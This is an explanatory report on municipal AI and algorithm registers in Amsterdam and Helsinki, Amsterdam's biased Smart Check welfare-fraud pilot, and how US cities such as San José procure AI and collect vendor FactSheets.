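| Data | The city anonymizes scans of paid-up cars after 48 hours and keeps the others for objections and appeals | How long it keeps the others |
| Technical design | Algorithms find the plate, adjust the image, read the characters and blur bystanders | Who supplied the software, and how accurate it is |

The entry is useful to someone who was wrongly fined, because it explains how the mistake could have happened and where to object. Its last line on technical design also says that the cars collect data on parking demand and types of permit holder. The entry is less useful for judging the system as a whole. The city gives a start date of July 2022 without explaining how the system could have been on the register in 2020. It also classes the system as both "impactful" and low risk. Both could be true if errors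 are rare, but the entry gives no error rate.

Such errors do occur in the Netherlands. Data School's *Algoritmes in actie* (2025) describes a woman who kept getting parking fines from a city she had never visited, because a scan car had misread a dented plate on someone else's car.

### The argument over registers

The philosopher Luciano Floridi welcomed the two registers within a month of their launch, in an editorial called "Artificial Intelligence as a Public Service". He thought exaggerated fears were keeping society from using AI well, and that a public list of everyday uses would help people see it as an ordinary utility. He also thought residents who could watch these services could influence how they worked, and that officials would make better decisions about how to use AI simply because "someone may be watching". He expected cities could easily add more systems.

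Corinne Cath and Fieke Jansen replied in *Dutch Comfort*, the 2021 commentary that called the entries largely uncontentious. They considered the registers a laudable first step but made several objections:

- Entries were voluntary, and the most sensitive systems, in welfare and law enforcement, were missing and likely to stay that way.
- Amsterdam listed only the city's own systems. Its entry on crowd monitoring left out police trials of facial recognition in the same places, and its parking entry left out scan cars run by companies.
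- A city registered a system after deciding to use it, so the register came too late for a debate about whether to use it at all.
- Amsterdam had removed two entries from its homepage in 2021 without explanation. One described a system that monitored whether people kept 1.5 meters apart during the pandemic.

They worried more broadly that a list of harmless systems would make AI in government look harmless. They called this "ethics theater", by analogy with security measures that make people feel safer without protecting them.

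### What do the cities register?

Cath and Jansen's prediction about sensitive systems was partly wrong. Amsterdam's list now includes software that deducts other income from welfare benefits, a form that can award a benefit automatically, face comparison for people registering with the government, and an analysis of where the city needs surveillance cameras. It also includes a welfare fraud model that the city tested and dropped. Floridi was right that a city could add such systems if it wanted to.

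The original criticism still applies to Helsinki's entries. The City of Helsinki's *Artificial intelligence register lets you see how Helsinki is augmenting services* describes the register as a window to all the AI systems the city currently uses. Yet the city also uses AI to support its communications work, according to a City of Helsinki (2026) document, and none of the register's nine entries covers this use.

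Amsterdam's page still covers only the municipality, so it leaves out the Dutch police, which are a national force. Other public bodies can use the national register, but registration is still not legally required. Parliament has discussed making it mandatory but has not passed a law, according to Bits of Freedom's *Lots of room for improvement surrounding the algorithm use in municipalities* (2025). The EU's AI Act requires a public database of high-risk systems but puts those for policing and migration in a non-public section.

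Amsterdam partly answers the objection about timing by listing five systems in development. But the Dutch publication standard allows early registration without requiring it, and Helsinki lists no systems in development. In April 2026, Helsinki invited suppliers to discuss a system of plate-reading cameras (City of Helsinki, *Kutsu markkinavuoropuheluun*, 2026). The notice appeared on the EU's procurement website, where a resident could have learned of the plan well before any register entry existed.

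Amsterdam also seems to handle old entries better than it did in 2021. The holiday rental model from the original three is still listed and labeled "out of use". The distance monitor does not appear on the list under its old name.

It is harder to tell how many systems are missing. Amsterdam's audit office once concluded that the city lacked a good overview of its own algorithms, according to Gemeente.nu's *Meerderheid gemeenten publiceert geen risico algoritmes*. Das and Guha's *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (2026) compared the Dutch national register with a separate European collection of public-sector AI projects. Only nine of the collection's 168 Dutch records had a confirmed match among the register's 1,507. Das and Guha warn that differences in names and descriptions could have hidden some matches, and the collection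 includes pilots that the Dutch register may never have covered, but nine is still very low.

### What do they disclose?

Das and Guha mainly studied which questions registers include. They gathered 8,368 records covering 72 countries and sorted the questions into 23 comparable fields. They left out city registers but included the Dutch national format, which Amsterdam's entries now follow.

All 16 formats compared had fields for the system's name and the responsible organization, and 14 had one for a description. Two had fields for risks (the Netherlands and the United States), two for the legal basis (France and the Netherlands), and two for external evaluation (France and the United States). Only the American format had a field for how to appeal. Amsterdam's parking entry explains how to object, but the city put this under risk management. Because the Dutch format has no field for appeals,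 another Dutch agency could fill in every field without mentioning them.

An inventory with more fields does not necessarily provide more information. The American inventory had 21 of the 23 fields, but agencies had filled in only 55 percent of them on average, while Argentina's had five fields and all were complete.

Amsterdam's own list has many gaps. The city classes 32 of the 61 systems as impactful, but the impact assessment field is empty for 11 of them. Five of the 11 are in use, including the face comparison system. An empty field could mean that nobody did an assessment or that nobody recorded it, and readers can't tell which, as with a missing hiring audit in New York. Amsterdam could solve this by requiring departments that did no assessment to enter "none" and give a reason.

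Only three of the 61 entries, about 5 percent, list a human rights assessment. *Algorithm Registers* (Nieuwenhuizen, 2025) found the same share across the Netherlands and reported that more than half of Dutch municipalities had registered no algorithms.

Cities have tried to agree on a better register format. In January 2023 the city network Eurocities launched the Algorithmic Transparency Standard, a common list of fields that any city can download and use. It builds on the Amsterdam and Helsinki registers. Wray (2023), in *Standard launched to help cities open up about algorithms*, reports that nine cities worked on it.

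*Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026) compares the Eurocities standard with the Dutch one. The Eurocities standard has a required field for training data, separate from the data the system uses in operation, while the Dutch standard has a single field for all data. The Eurocities standard also has fields for how the city monitors performance, how staff can intervene and how people can object, and an optional field for bias in the data. But cities do not have to use the standard, so its "required" fields mean little. Every answer is also free text, so a city could fill in the performance field with a sentence about regular monitoring and give no results.

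Peljto and colleagues also assessed two German platforms that publish information about AI systems, using a checklist based on the goals of a 2025 proposal for a German national register. The biggest gaps were in training data and risk assessments. Some gaps were to be expected, since the platforms were not built to the proposal's design. Still, as with Amsterdam's entries, readers learn what a system is for but very little about how well it works.

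### Does anyone use the registers?

The Dutch government says its register is primarily for citizens but increasingly serves public authorities, supervisors and researchers. Rotterdam's audit office concluded in 2024 that it was unclear whom the city's register was supposed to inform. Helsinki invites residents to send feedback on its *Get to know AI Register* page, but the page does not report any feedback received or what the city did about it.

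The clearest example of outsiders using a register is a study of the ten largest Dutch municipalities by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom (2025). The group consulted the national register, other public documents and news reports to work out what to ask for, then filed freedom of information requests for the impact assessments. At least eight of the ten cities missed the legal deadline. Amsterdam was one of four that supplied documents, and these, rather than the register, showed that cities could not always justify using an algorithm.

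In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) tested what informed readers could learn from one register entry. The entry described Avola, a tool that applies welfare eligibility rules and advises caseworkers in an unnamed Dutch city. The eight participants were four city employees, two people from a municipal ombudsman's office and two from civil society groups. In workshops, six of them marked up a large map of the system, based mainly on the register entry, and noted what was missing or unclear. The researchers then used a method from safety engineering to work out how the whole arrangement could fail, for example if a caseworker accepted a wrong recommendation and nobody noticed a pattern in the complaints.

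The entry listed the data, the legal provisions, the complaints procedure and the caseworker's role. It also recorded that the city had assessed the effects on privacy and fundamental rights, but gave only a "yes" for each assessment. Participants from civil society asked who had done the assessments, when, and whether they still applied to the current version of the software. They also pointed out that the entry could not show the conditions in which caseworkers make decisions, such as time pressure. One ombudsman employee said the register gave an "illusion of explanatory power".

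The city let the researchers read the unpublished fundamental rights assessment. They found no evidence of rights violations, but the answer on error rates was that errors were "so marginal that no number can be attached to" them. That may be true, but knowing it requires counting the errors. A reader who saw only the "yes" in the register would have had no reason to suspect that the city had not counted them.

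The study had eight participants, too few to show how common these problems are, and the failures it describes are hypothetical. Because the participants were recruited to read the entries, the study shows what capable people can learn from an entry, but not whether they would have read it unprompted.

### Has an entry ever changed a system?

None of these studies documents a case where a published entry led a city to change or stop a system. Amsterdam's list includes 11 retired systems, but they may have been retired for other reasons. The entry for the dropped welfare model, the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, gives an end date of September 2023 but no reason. It still describes the pilot as if it were under way and lists the model's advantages, including more equal treatment of different groups.

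There is better evidence that registers affect the officials who fill them in. Nieuwenhuizen found that registration makes officials consider whether a system is justified, what its legal basis is and how they manage its risks. She concludes that registers are not yet a meaningful tool for transparency but are "a meaningful box-ticking exercise" for public organizations. This partly supports Floridi, although the benefit may come from completing the form rather than from outside scrutiny. The benefit is also hard to separate from the effects of Amsterdam's other checks, which begin with the question of whether the city should want the system at all.

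A randomized trial could measure the effect of outside readers. The Dutch government could pick half of the register entries at random and add error rates, a summary of the impact assessment and the name of the official who can switch the system off. Researchers would compare how many systems agencies changed or stopped in each half over the following years. They would need to count these from contracts and council papers rather than the register, because fuller entries might also record changes more reliably.

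The trial would have to be large. Suppose agencies normally change or stop 5 percent of systems during the trial, and fuller entries raise this to 10 percent. Researchers would need about 435 systems in each half for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, and somewhat more because systems run by the same agency are not independent. Amsterdam has far too few systems, but the national Algorithm Register had 1,424 entries in May 2026.

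The effect on officials would be harder to measure, since it happens before publication. The government could help municipalities that have registered nothing to begin registering, choosing at random which get help first, and compare those with the ones still waiting. But researchers would first have to list the systems in both groups, and making that list might prompt officials to reflect on the systems in the same way as registering them.

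Requesting the documents behind Amsterdam's 11 retirements would be a much easier start. If even one decision cited a question from someone who had read the register entry, the documents would show that registers can work, though not how often they do.

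## Amsterdam's test of a welfare fraud model

In 2023, Amsterdam tested and dropped Smart Check, a model that scored applications for welfare benefits and flagged those that seemed worth investigating. The city gave journalists far more information about the model than its entry in the algorithm register contains. MIT Technology Review, the nonprofit newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw published their findings in June 2025, in an article that the Pulitzer Center also published as *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

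Independent evaluations of public systems in real use are still fairly rare, according to *Applied and Filtered*. Amsterdam disclosed several versions of the model, but European privacy law kept it from sharing applicants' records. Instead, the journalists wrote tests, and city staff ran them on the records and sent back totals for each group. The journalists acknowledge in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* that this required some trust, and that the city could not fully reproduce its own earlier figures. Their results still largely match the city's internal reports.

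### How the model scored applications

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can pass the application to investigators, who can request bank records, summon the applicant or visit their home unannounced. Investigators find nothing wrong in more than half of their investigations.

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the caseworker's first screening. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of those investigations. In one document, it projected savings of €2.4 million a year and up to 125 fewer people facing debt collection.

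The model used 15 characteristics, including previous benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. Its designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid substitutes for them, such as postal codes. An older system in Amsterdam, the Fraud Scorecard, had counted gender, neighborhood and parenthood as risk factors.

Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that learns how much each characteristic should raise or lower the score and adds up the effects. Staff can see what produced a score, which is much harder with most machine learning models. The model flagged every application that scored above 0.56.

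According to the Algorithm Register, when the model flagged an application, one employee checked whether it needed investigation, a second investigated it, and a third made the final decision.

### Bias in the first version

The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations to learn which characteristics were associated with applications that had deserved investigation. If investigators had wrongly suspected one group more often than another, the model could learn the same bias. The city admitted that its labels involved subjective judgment.

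The training data also covered only people whom someone had already chosen to investigate. More than half of these cases were labeled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 percent of people.

In May 2022, the city's analysts tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14 percent more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

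Lighthouse Reports calculated the original model's error rates in several ways:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share wrongly flagged among those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on every measure except the last, where a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake. An impact ratio like the one New York requires would use only the first row, which doesn't show whether the flags were right.

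Amsterdam defined fairness by the second row because it wanted to spread the burden of pointless investigations evenly. On that measure, the model was about 30 percent more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones. The figures also imply that about 60 percent of the non-Dutch applications in these data deserved investigation, compared with 47 percent of the Dutch ones. When groups differ like this, making a model fairer on one measure tends to make it less fair on another.

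### Correcting the training data

The analysts corrected the model by reweighting, or giving some past cases more influence on what the model learns. Among cases that deserved investigation, they gave more weight to those of people with a Western nationality and less to those of people with a non-Western one. They did the opposite among cases that did not deserve investigation. This weakened the link in the data between a non-Western nationality and a faulty application, so the model was less likely to rely on characteristics that indirectly indicated nationality.

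On the data the city had, the corrected model wrongly flagged nearly the same share of Western and non-Western applicants, and in internal tests it was 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers. But the city had corrected only for nationality. The first version had also wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and that gap grew after the correction.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, made the broader objection that a model could treat migrants fairly as a group but still treat migrant women unfairly. A model corrected for that, he argued, could still be unfair to migrant women in certain postal codes. A city can't test every combination, but it can test the main ones, and Amsterdam could have checked at least nationality and sex together.

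Several bodies approved the project, including the city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte.

### The live pilot

The city tested the corrected model on new applications between April and August 2023 (Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot from June). It told applicants about the test on the application form and let them opt out, but nobody did. *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering* (Çapkurt, 2025), an article on legal protection against risk profiling, reports that the model scored 1,582 applications and flagged 408, or 26 percent. Employees completed a six-question checklist for each flagged application so that they would not simply accept the model's result.

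This time the bias was reversed. The model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also led to more investigations, although the city had built it to reduce them.

The excess flags are easier to explain than the bias. Suppose an applicant's details double the odds that an application deserves investigation. In training data where half of the cases deserved it, the applicant's probability is 67 percent, which is above the cutoff of 0.56. If only 7 percent of real applications deserve it, the same details give a probability of 13 percent. A model trained on such data will therefore overestimate the risk in real applications. A higher cutoff would have fixed this, as Lighthouse Reports points out, but would not necessarily have removed the bias.

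The city and the journalists disagree about whether Smart Check was better than caseworkers. The city's evaluation concluded that the model selected applications more effectively, and Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, reports fewer false positives. Lighthouse Reports found that the chance of a flagged application deserving investigation barely changed. The model replaced the caseworkers' first screening during the pilot, so the two were not compared on the same applications. The city could have had caseworkers screen a random half of the applications in the old way for comparison.

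The pilot was also rather small for measuring bias. Suppose half of the applicants were women and half of the 408 flags were wrong. Even if the model treated the sexes equally, a gap of 22 percent or more would appear by chance about one time in eight. The city would have needed about 5,400 applications for an 80 percent chance of detecting a real gap of that size. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted perhaps 12 more months of testing, which would have brought the total to roughly 5,400 applications.

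In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, told the city council that he had decided to stop the project. The city later estimated that it had spent about €500,000 on it, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

### How a corrected model can become biased again

An invented example shows how a correction can work on old data and fail on new applicants. The old data includes 100 Dutch and 100 non-Dutch applicants. The first version of the model flags everyone with several addresses on file, including 10 Dutch and 20 non-Dutch applicants whose applications have nothing wrong with them. The city then adjusts the model until it flags people who have received benefits before, which wrongly flags 15 applicants from each group.

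| Version and data | Dutch wrongly flagged, per 100 | Non-Dutch wrongly flagged, per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| First version, old data | 10 | 20 |
| Corrected version, old data | 15 | 15 |
| Corrected version, new applicants | 24 | 12 |

Among the new applicants, 24 Dutch and 12 non-Dutch people have received benefits before and have nothing wrong in their applications. The unchanged model now wrongly flags twice as many Dutch as non-Dutch applicants, because it was fair only for the mix of people in the old data.

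The mix can differ because of how the city collected the old data. If caseworkers seldom investigated Dutch applicants who had received benefits before, few of them would appear in records of past investigations, however many applied. The mix of people who apply can also change from year to year. Lighthouse Reports did not establish which explanation, if either, applies to Smart Check.

### The recipients' objections

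The Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and others, opposed Smart Check before the May 2022 test showed bias against migrants and men. City employees presented the plan in the fall of 2021. After two more meetings, the council wrote in March 2022 that the experiment affected residents' fundamental rights and "should be discontinued".

It objected to treating age as a sign of fraud and to using algorithms on residents' data without transparency or democratic control. It also considered the project disproportionate, because only around 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. The city removed age and some other variables and went ahead with the project.

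The 3 percent figure is a good argument against calling this fraud detection. At that rate, about 47 of the 1,582 applications in the pilot would be fraudulent, so even if the model had caught all of them, its other 361 flags would have been on people who had committed no fraud. But the city was also looking for honest mistakes, which can leave people in debt if nobody notices them until later. Caseworkers also already checked every application, so applicants would have faced some scrutiny without the model.

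Officials could also reply that caseworkers were biased, since the city's test of its existing process found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, said that dropping Smart Check was a decision to return to a process with its own biases. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, said the council had always considered the existing process discriminatory.

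Berkers is right that stopping the model did not make the process fair, but the pilot did not show that the model was fairer than caseworkers, and its bias was in the same direction as theirs. He also does not answer the objection of principle from De Zwart and the council, who doubted that a city should judge applicants by patterns in other people's records at all. A lower error rate would not have changed their minds. Better safeguards might not persuade other recipients either. In a study that used Smart Check as its example, a hypothetical right of appeal only slightly increased recipients' trust, according to Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged*.

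The city has been slower to deal with its caseworkers' bias. The city council had already asked how the welfare department prevented bias in handling applications, and the city described its steps so far in a letter (City of Amsterdam, 2020). After the pilot, the city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process, but by June 2025 it had postponed the report several times.

### Why Amsterdam could stop

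After the correction, Smart Check passed the city's main bias test. Several official reviewers had approved it, and the city had gone ahead despite objections from de Zwart and the Participation Council. If the assessment had ended there, the city would have cleared the model for use. But before committing to it, the city tried it on a limited number of real cases in a live pilot. A wrong flag could delay someone's benefits, but the pilot revealed a problem that the earlier checks had missed.

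The city had also decided beforehand what to measure. Openresearch.amsterdam lists the goals as detecting more unlawful applications, reducing false positives, reducing bias and making decisions easier to explain. Officials could compare the results with these goals, but none had a numerical target. Groot Wassink stopped the project because the city could not rule out discrimination with certainty. Çapkurt, who is also vice-chair of the Personal Data Commission, objects that nobody can ever do that, and that the question is how much bias is acceptable. She is right, and setting a limit on bias before the pilot would have made the decision easier to defend to both sides.

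Groot Wassink was free to cancel the project because city staff had built the model, so there was no vendor contract to break, and caseworkers could resume the screening. He also had political reasons to cancel. He told the council that other parties would "rightly" have criticized him for continuing with a biased algorithm. The city council had little part in starting the project. Its members learned of the pilot only in March 2023, shortly before it began, but they discussed the evaluation and agreed to the cancellation in April 2024.

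Rotterdam had no comparable test of its welfare fraud model, which ran for years before the city's audit office and then journalists examined it. The model ranked people already receiving benefits, using information such as their clothing and their fluency in Dutch, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*. Argos, a Dutch investigative program, reported on the model in December 2021 (Tweede Kamer, 2022). In 2023, Lighthouse Reports found that the model was biased against women, parents and people whose first language was not Dutch. The city has since stopped using it.

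Rotterdam told the journalists that it had never run code to check whether the model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. Its officials therefore had no test result that could have prompted them to stop using the model, which was in routine use and would keep running until someone intervened. Amsterdam's pilot had an end date, after which the city had to decide whether to continue.

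## How US cities buy AI and what they ask of vendors

American cities buy most of their AI, so they have to set their conditions at the time of purchase. Amsterdam, by contrast, could cancel Smart Check without breaking a contract because city staff had built it. Nari Johnson and colleagues interviewed 19 employees in seven US cities between December 2023 and June 2024 for *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*. Five of the seven cities could not develop AI themselves. The researchers found the cities through professional contacts. Most were large and probably had more AI expertise than the average city.

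### The standard purchase

Cities buy AI under the same rules they use to buy pencils and school buses. A large purchase usually goes through six steps, and a city can ask about AI at each one.

| Step | What happens | A question about AI that fits here |
|---|---|---|
| Need | A department describes a problem it wants to solve | Does the job need AI, and what else did staff consider? |
| Request for proposals (RFP) | The city publishes its requirements, and vendors send bids | What data did the vendor train the system on, and how often is it wrong? |
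| Scoring | Staff score the bids and watch demonstrations by the best few vendors | Are the test results good enough for this use? |
| Contract | The city and the winner agree on a price and duties, and in some cities the council votes | Can the city test the system, and who pays if someone sues over bias? |
| Use | Staff run the system with the vendor's support | Does it work on this city's own cases? |
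| Renewal | The city extends the contract, invites new bids or lets it end | What went wrong, and which AI features has the vendor added? |

In one city, ten employees scored each bid from 1 to 15 on criteria such as the project plan and the team's qualifications, then met to pick three vendors for live demonstrations. Adding up points like this can let high scores on other criteria offset a terrible answer about AI. Suppose one of five criteria is the AI's safety. A vendor that scores 1 on safety and 14 on each of the other four gets 57 points, beating a vendor that scores 11 on all five and gets 55. The city can prevent this by setting a minimum score for safety.

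Cities generally had to sign a contract before they could use the product, so they negotiated before they knew what might go wrong. They seldom renegotiated, and when problems appeared, several employees regretted the terms. One city had trouble reaching its vendor, then discovered that its contract allowed five support calls. A short trial, like San Antonio's pilots, would let a city find some of these problems before it signs the main contract.

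Vendors often provided no performance results after the sale. One city wanted to check that its gunshot detection system still worked, but the vendor didn't share any evaluations or explain how to do one, so city staff developed their own measures. A city that measures performance itself can use the results when negotiating a renewal. Many employees thought monitoring was the vendor's job, although a vendor has little reason to report that its product is getting worse.

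### Ways around the process

The seven-city study concludes that cities acquire most of their AI without a formal competition. That conclusion comes from interviews, not a count of purchases, but the employees described several common routes:

- An employee buys a tool that costs less than the purchasing threshold, often with a city payment card.
- An employee signs up for a free tool. One used a free transcription service that lacked a proper way to get people's consent and might have exposed residents' information to the vendor.
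- A company, foundation or university donates a system. Palantir, a data analytics company, gave New Orleans its predictive policing software as a "philanthropic gift".
- The city borrows a contract that another government has already negotiated, which is called piggybacking. It often adds no terms of its own.
- A vendor adds AI to software the city already has, so there is no new purchase to review.

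Thresholds differ by city, and the study withholds the amounts to protect the cities' anonymity. In one city, the IT department had little control over purchases below a five-figure sum and often learned of them only afterward. Another city centrally reviewed anything involving a vendor, including gifts. So a city can close most of these routes if it is willing to do the extra work.

Borrowing a contract is easier to defend than the other routes because it saves a small city months of work, and the original may have come from a larger government with better lawyers. If that government negotiated good AI terms, the borrower gets them too. But many of the contracts available to borrow were presumably written before anyone thought to ask about AI.

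### A $20 assistant and a $2 million system

Suppose a city lets employees spend up to $10,000 without central review. A housing caseworker pays $20 a month for a general-purpose AI assistant and uses it to summarize applications for emergency housing and suggest which are most urgent. The water department wants a $2 million system that predicts which pipes will burst.

| | Assistant | Analytics system |
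|---|---|---|
| Cost | $240 a year | $2 million |
| Competitive bids | No | Yes |
| Who reviews the purchase | Nobody except the caseworker | Purchasing, legal and IT staff, and perhaps the council |
| Terms | The vendor's standard terms of use | A negotiated contract |
| A plausible error | A family in danger goes to the bottom of the pile | A crew digs up a sound pipe |

The city reviews only the analytics system, though the assistant could do more harm to a resident. Even subscriptions for forty caseworkers would cost only $9,600 a year.

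The threshold protects the city's money, as the city intended. A procurement director told the researchers that thresholds "triage risk, by defining the [riskiest projects] based on dollar value". A useless subscription wastes $240, and a competition to choose one would cost far more in staff time. But the harm to residents depends mostly on what employees do with a tool. The same caseworker could have used the assistant for something harmless, and an employee can switch from a harmless use to a dangerous one without buying anything.

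Even expensive contracts can lack AI accountability requirements. Michigan signed a $52 million contract for MiDAS, an unemployment benefits system that wrongly accused more than 34,000 people of fraud between 2013 and 2015. According to the Federation of American Scientists, neither that contract nor the $78 million one for its replacement included meaningful terms on bias testing or independent audits.

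### Why some cities review AI separately

Three of the seven cities had set up an AI review outside the purchasing process. An employee who wants an AI tool files a request, and IT specialists assess its risk and decide how closely to review it. "If it's low risk, I'll approve it, and you'll be on your way tomorrow!" one reviewer said. Such a review can cover free and cheap tools, but only if someone reports them. One city built its review into its online purchasing system, which made staff fairly confident that they would catch AI tools. In most of the other cities, IT staff got involved only after a formal competition had begun.

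San José's *AI Handbook* (2024) explains how the city sorts AI tools by risk. Reviewers consider whether people can opt out and how much harm the system could do, including how long the harm would last and whether the city could reverse it. Medium-risk and high-risk systems get a full review.

Under these rules, the caseworker's use of the assistant would probably be at least medium risk, because applicants can't opt out and could lose a place to sleep. Using generative AI for general research is low risk, as long as the results stay out of public documents, policies and decisions. The pipe system would also need a review, because San José reviews any AI system expensive enough to require an RFP, though a low price doesn't exempt a system from review.

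That design is sensible, but it would still miss a caseworker who used a free account and told nobody. A city can reduce the temptation to do this by providing an approved assistant. In October 2025, San José announced a competition for a generative AI platform for its staff (City of San José, *San José to Release RFP for Generative AI Platform*, 2025). Unlike 40 separate subscriptions, a citywide purchase also gives the city a contract to negotiate.

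The City of San José's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2024) requires the city to stop using a system if staff or the privacy officer decide that it no longer produces a positive outcome, unless the chief information officer makes an exception. Before buying a system, a department has to state who can switch the system off and how the department would provide the service without it. StateScoop's *San Jose, California, city leaders vote to make AI coalition an independent nonprofit* reports that the city approved an updated policy framework in April 2026, so some of these details may have changed.

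Reviewers also need the power to block a purchase. In one of the seven cities, the council had adopted a policy requiring AI review. When a vendor told an IT director there that basic information about its model's performance was "proprietary", she refused to buy the product. In other cities, reviewers could only advise, and many purchases went ahead even though the vendor had not met the city's standards.

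### What cities can get from vendors

Vendors refused many of the cities' requests, often citing intellectual property. They would not reveal whether their training data included copyrighted material, or give accuracy figures for different demographic groups. Some refused to let a city turn off new AI features or keep its data from being used to train the vendor's models.

A city had more bargaining power when it could easily stop using a vendor's product. One city stopped paying for Zoom because it was "uncomfortable with their AI notetaker". Video call services are fairly easy to replace, but several employees could not disable AI features in office software that their whole city relied on.

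Some vendors did cooperate. A maker of autonomous drones was open about the system's limits, and the city changed its rules to keep the drones out of places where they were less accurate.

A vendor's full answer helps only if someone at the city can judge it. A privacy specialist said her department asked vendors for figures such as R-squared, which measures how closely a model's predictions fit the data, but did not know what counted as good. Published guidance mostly leaves that decision to each city. Other cities did not ask vendors such questions. In one purchase of a chatbot, the risk of wrong answers was "not part of the conversation".

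### The GovAI Coalition's FactSheet

In 2023, San José also found companies reluctant to answer questions about privacy and their use of data. It contacted other governments with the same problem, and about 50 agencies met that November, according to the GovAI Coalition's *Government AI Coalition* page. By April 2026, the coalition had more than 3,000 members from over 900 agencies, according to Government Technology's *San Jose City Council Makes GovAI Coalition a Nonprofit*. The city council voted that month to make it an independent nonprofit, which was expected to take about nine months. Volunteers had done much of the work, and San José Spotlight reports that some foundations were reluctant to fund a government-run body.

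The GovAI Coalition's best-known document is its *AI FactSheet for Third Party Systems*, a form with 23 open-ended questions for vendors. The questions cover the system's purpose, the data the vendor trained and tested it on, how well it performs, where it works badly and what biases it has. The form opens with a warning that vendors' answers may become public, and the coalition keeps a registry of completed forms.

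*Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examines 39 FactSheets that vendors had completed by October 2025. The researchers scored each answer from 1 to 3 for how much information it contained, and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies. They also took part in the coalition's meetings and worked with its leaders, which makes their rather critical findings more convincing.

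Vendors were best at explaining what their products were for, and 16 of the 39 FactSheets got the top score for this. 22 got the lowest score for what they said about training data. One vendor wrote only that it had collected its data "with proprietary methods", and another that it had used "tens of thousands of images".

Of the 39 FactSheets, 21 contained no performance results. In 18 of those 21, the vendor named a way of measuring performance but gave no number. Other FactSheets gave a number without the information needed to interpret it, such as "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". If the test consisted of easy questions, 90 percent could be poor. None of the vendors that reported results had used a public dataset, so a city could not repeat a vendor's test or use it to compare two products.

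No published study seems to compare vendors' FactSheet answers with independent tests. Kuehnert and colleagues measured how much vendors disclosed but not whether it was accurate, and the coalition mainly checks that the form is complete. A vendor could therefore exaggerate with little risk of being caught, though many give answers too vague to be proved false.

Vendors had understandable reasons for writing so little. Anything they send to a government may become a public record, and one feared its answers would go "right into your competitor's hands". Many also build their products on another company's model and don't know what data went into it. But neither reason explains why a vendor can't report how often its own product makes mistakes.

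Kuehnert and colleagues recommend that cities use the FactSheet to start a conversation with vendors, not as proof of quality. One agency employee described a vendor that gave imperfect but honest answers because it did not think the questions were a trap. This advice works well for a large purchase with months of meetings, but it helps much less when a city buys a subscription online and has nobody at the vendor to talk to.

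### San José's register

San José publishes some of this material in a register of AI systems it started in January 2023, on its *AI Reviews & Inventory* page. An entry can include the vendor's FactSheet, an impact assessment by city staff and the privacy office's decision. Readers can see both the vendor's claims and the city's assessment of them, which they usually can't in Amsterdam's register.

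The entry for Google's translation software, which the city uses for its 311 service, includes test results measured with BLEU, a score that compares a machine's translation with a human's. The software scored 74 from English to Vietnamese but only 34 from Vietnamese to English, which staff depend on to understand residents' requests. According to the entry, Google discourages comparing scores across languages. On the entry's rough scale, a score of 34 means "understandable to good" translations, and a score above 60 means the quality is often better than a human's. The city approved the software and recommended improving its Vietnamese to English translation.

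City staff seem to have written part of Google's FactSheet themselves. The entry for conditions in which the system performs poorly starts with "We can infer", followed by a guess based on the training data. A small vendor that wants the city's business has more reason than Google to fill in the form.

The FactSheet for software that gives buses priority at traffic lights lists the measure of error but no value for it. Staff rode the buses and compared the predicted arrival times with the real ones. This test was cheap, needed no access to the vendor's model, and provided evidence of the predictions' accuracy that was missing from the vendor's form.

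The entry for Wordly, which translates public meetings, shows why somebody needs to read vendors' answers critically. The vendor acknowledges that its system favors masculine pronouns when translating into languages with grammatical gender. Asked later whether anyone has studied the system's bias or accuracy, the vendor says bias affecting accuracy is generally "not present in the type of models used by Wordly". That answer doesn't mention a study, and it is hard to reconcile with the first because a wrong pronoun is an error.

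San José keeps its register under an administrative policy, and vendors provide documentation when the privacy officer asks for it. San Francisco imposes a similar duty by law. Chapter 22J requires departments and vendors to answer 22 standard questions about AI in use, except for systems used only for internal administration or cybersecurity, according to the City of San Francisco's *San Francisco AI Use Inventory (Chapter 22J)*.

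### Contract clauses in San José, Amsterdam and the EU

A FactSheet contains the information a vendor is willing to disclose. The coalition's Vendor Agreement, a set of terms that a city can attach to a contract, would let the city check that information. Under the agreement, the vendor has to prepare a plan for incidents involving the AI, fix problems that arise, and give the city a way to monitor and audit the system's performance.

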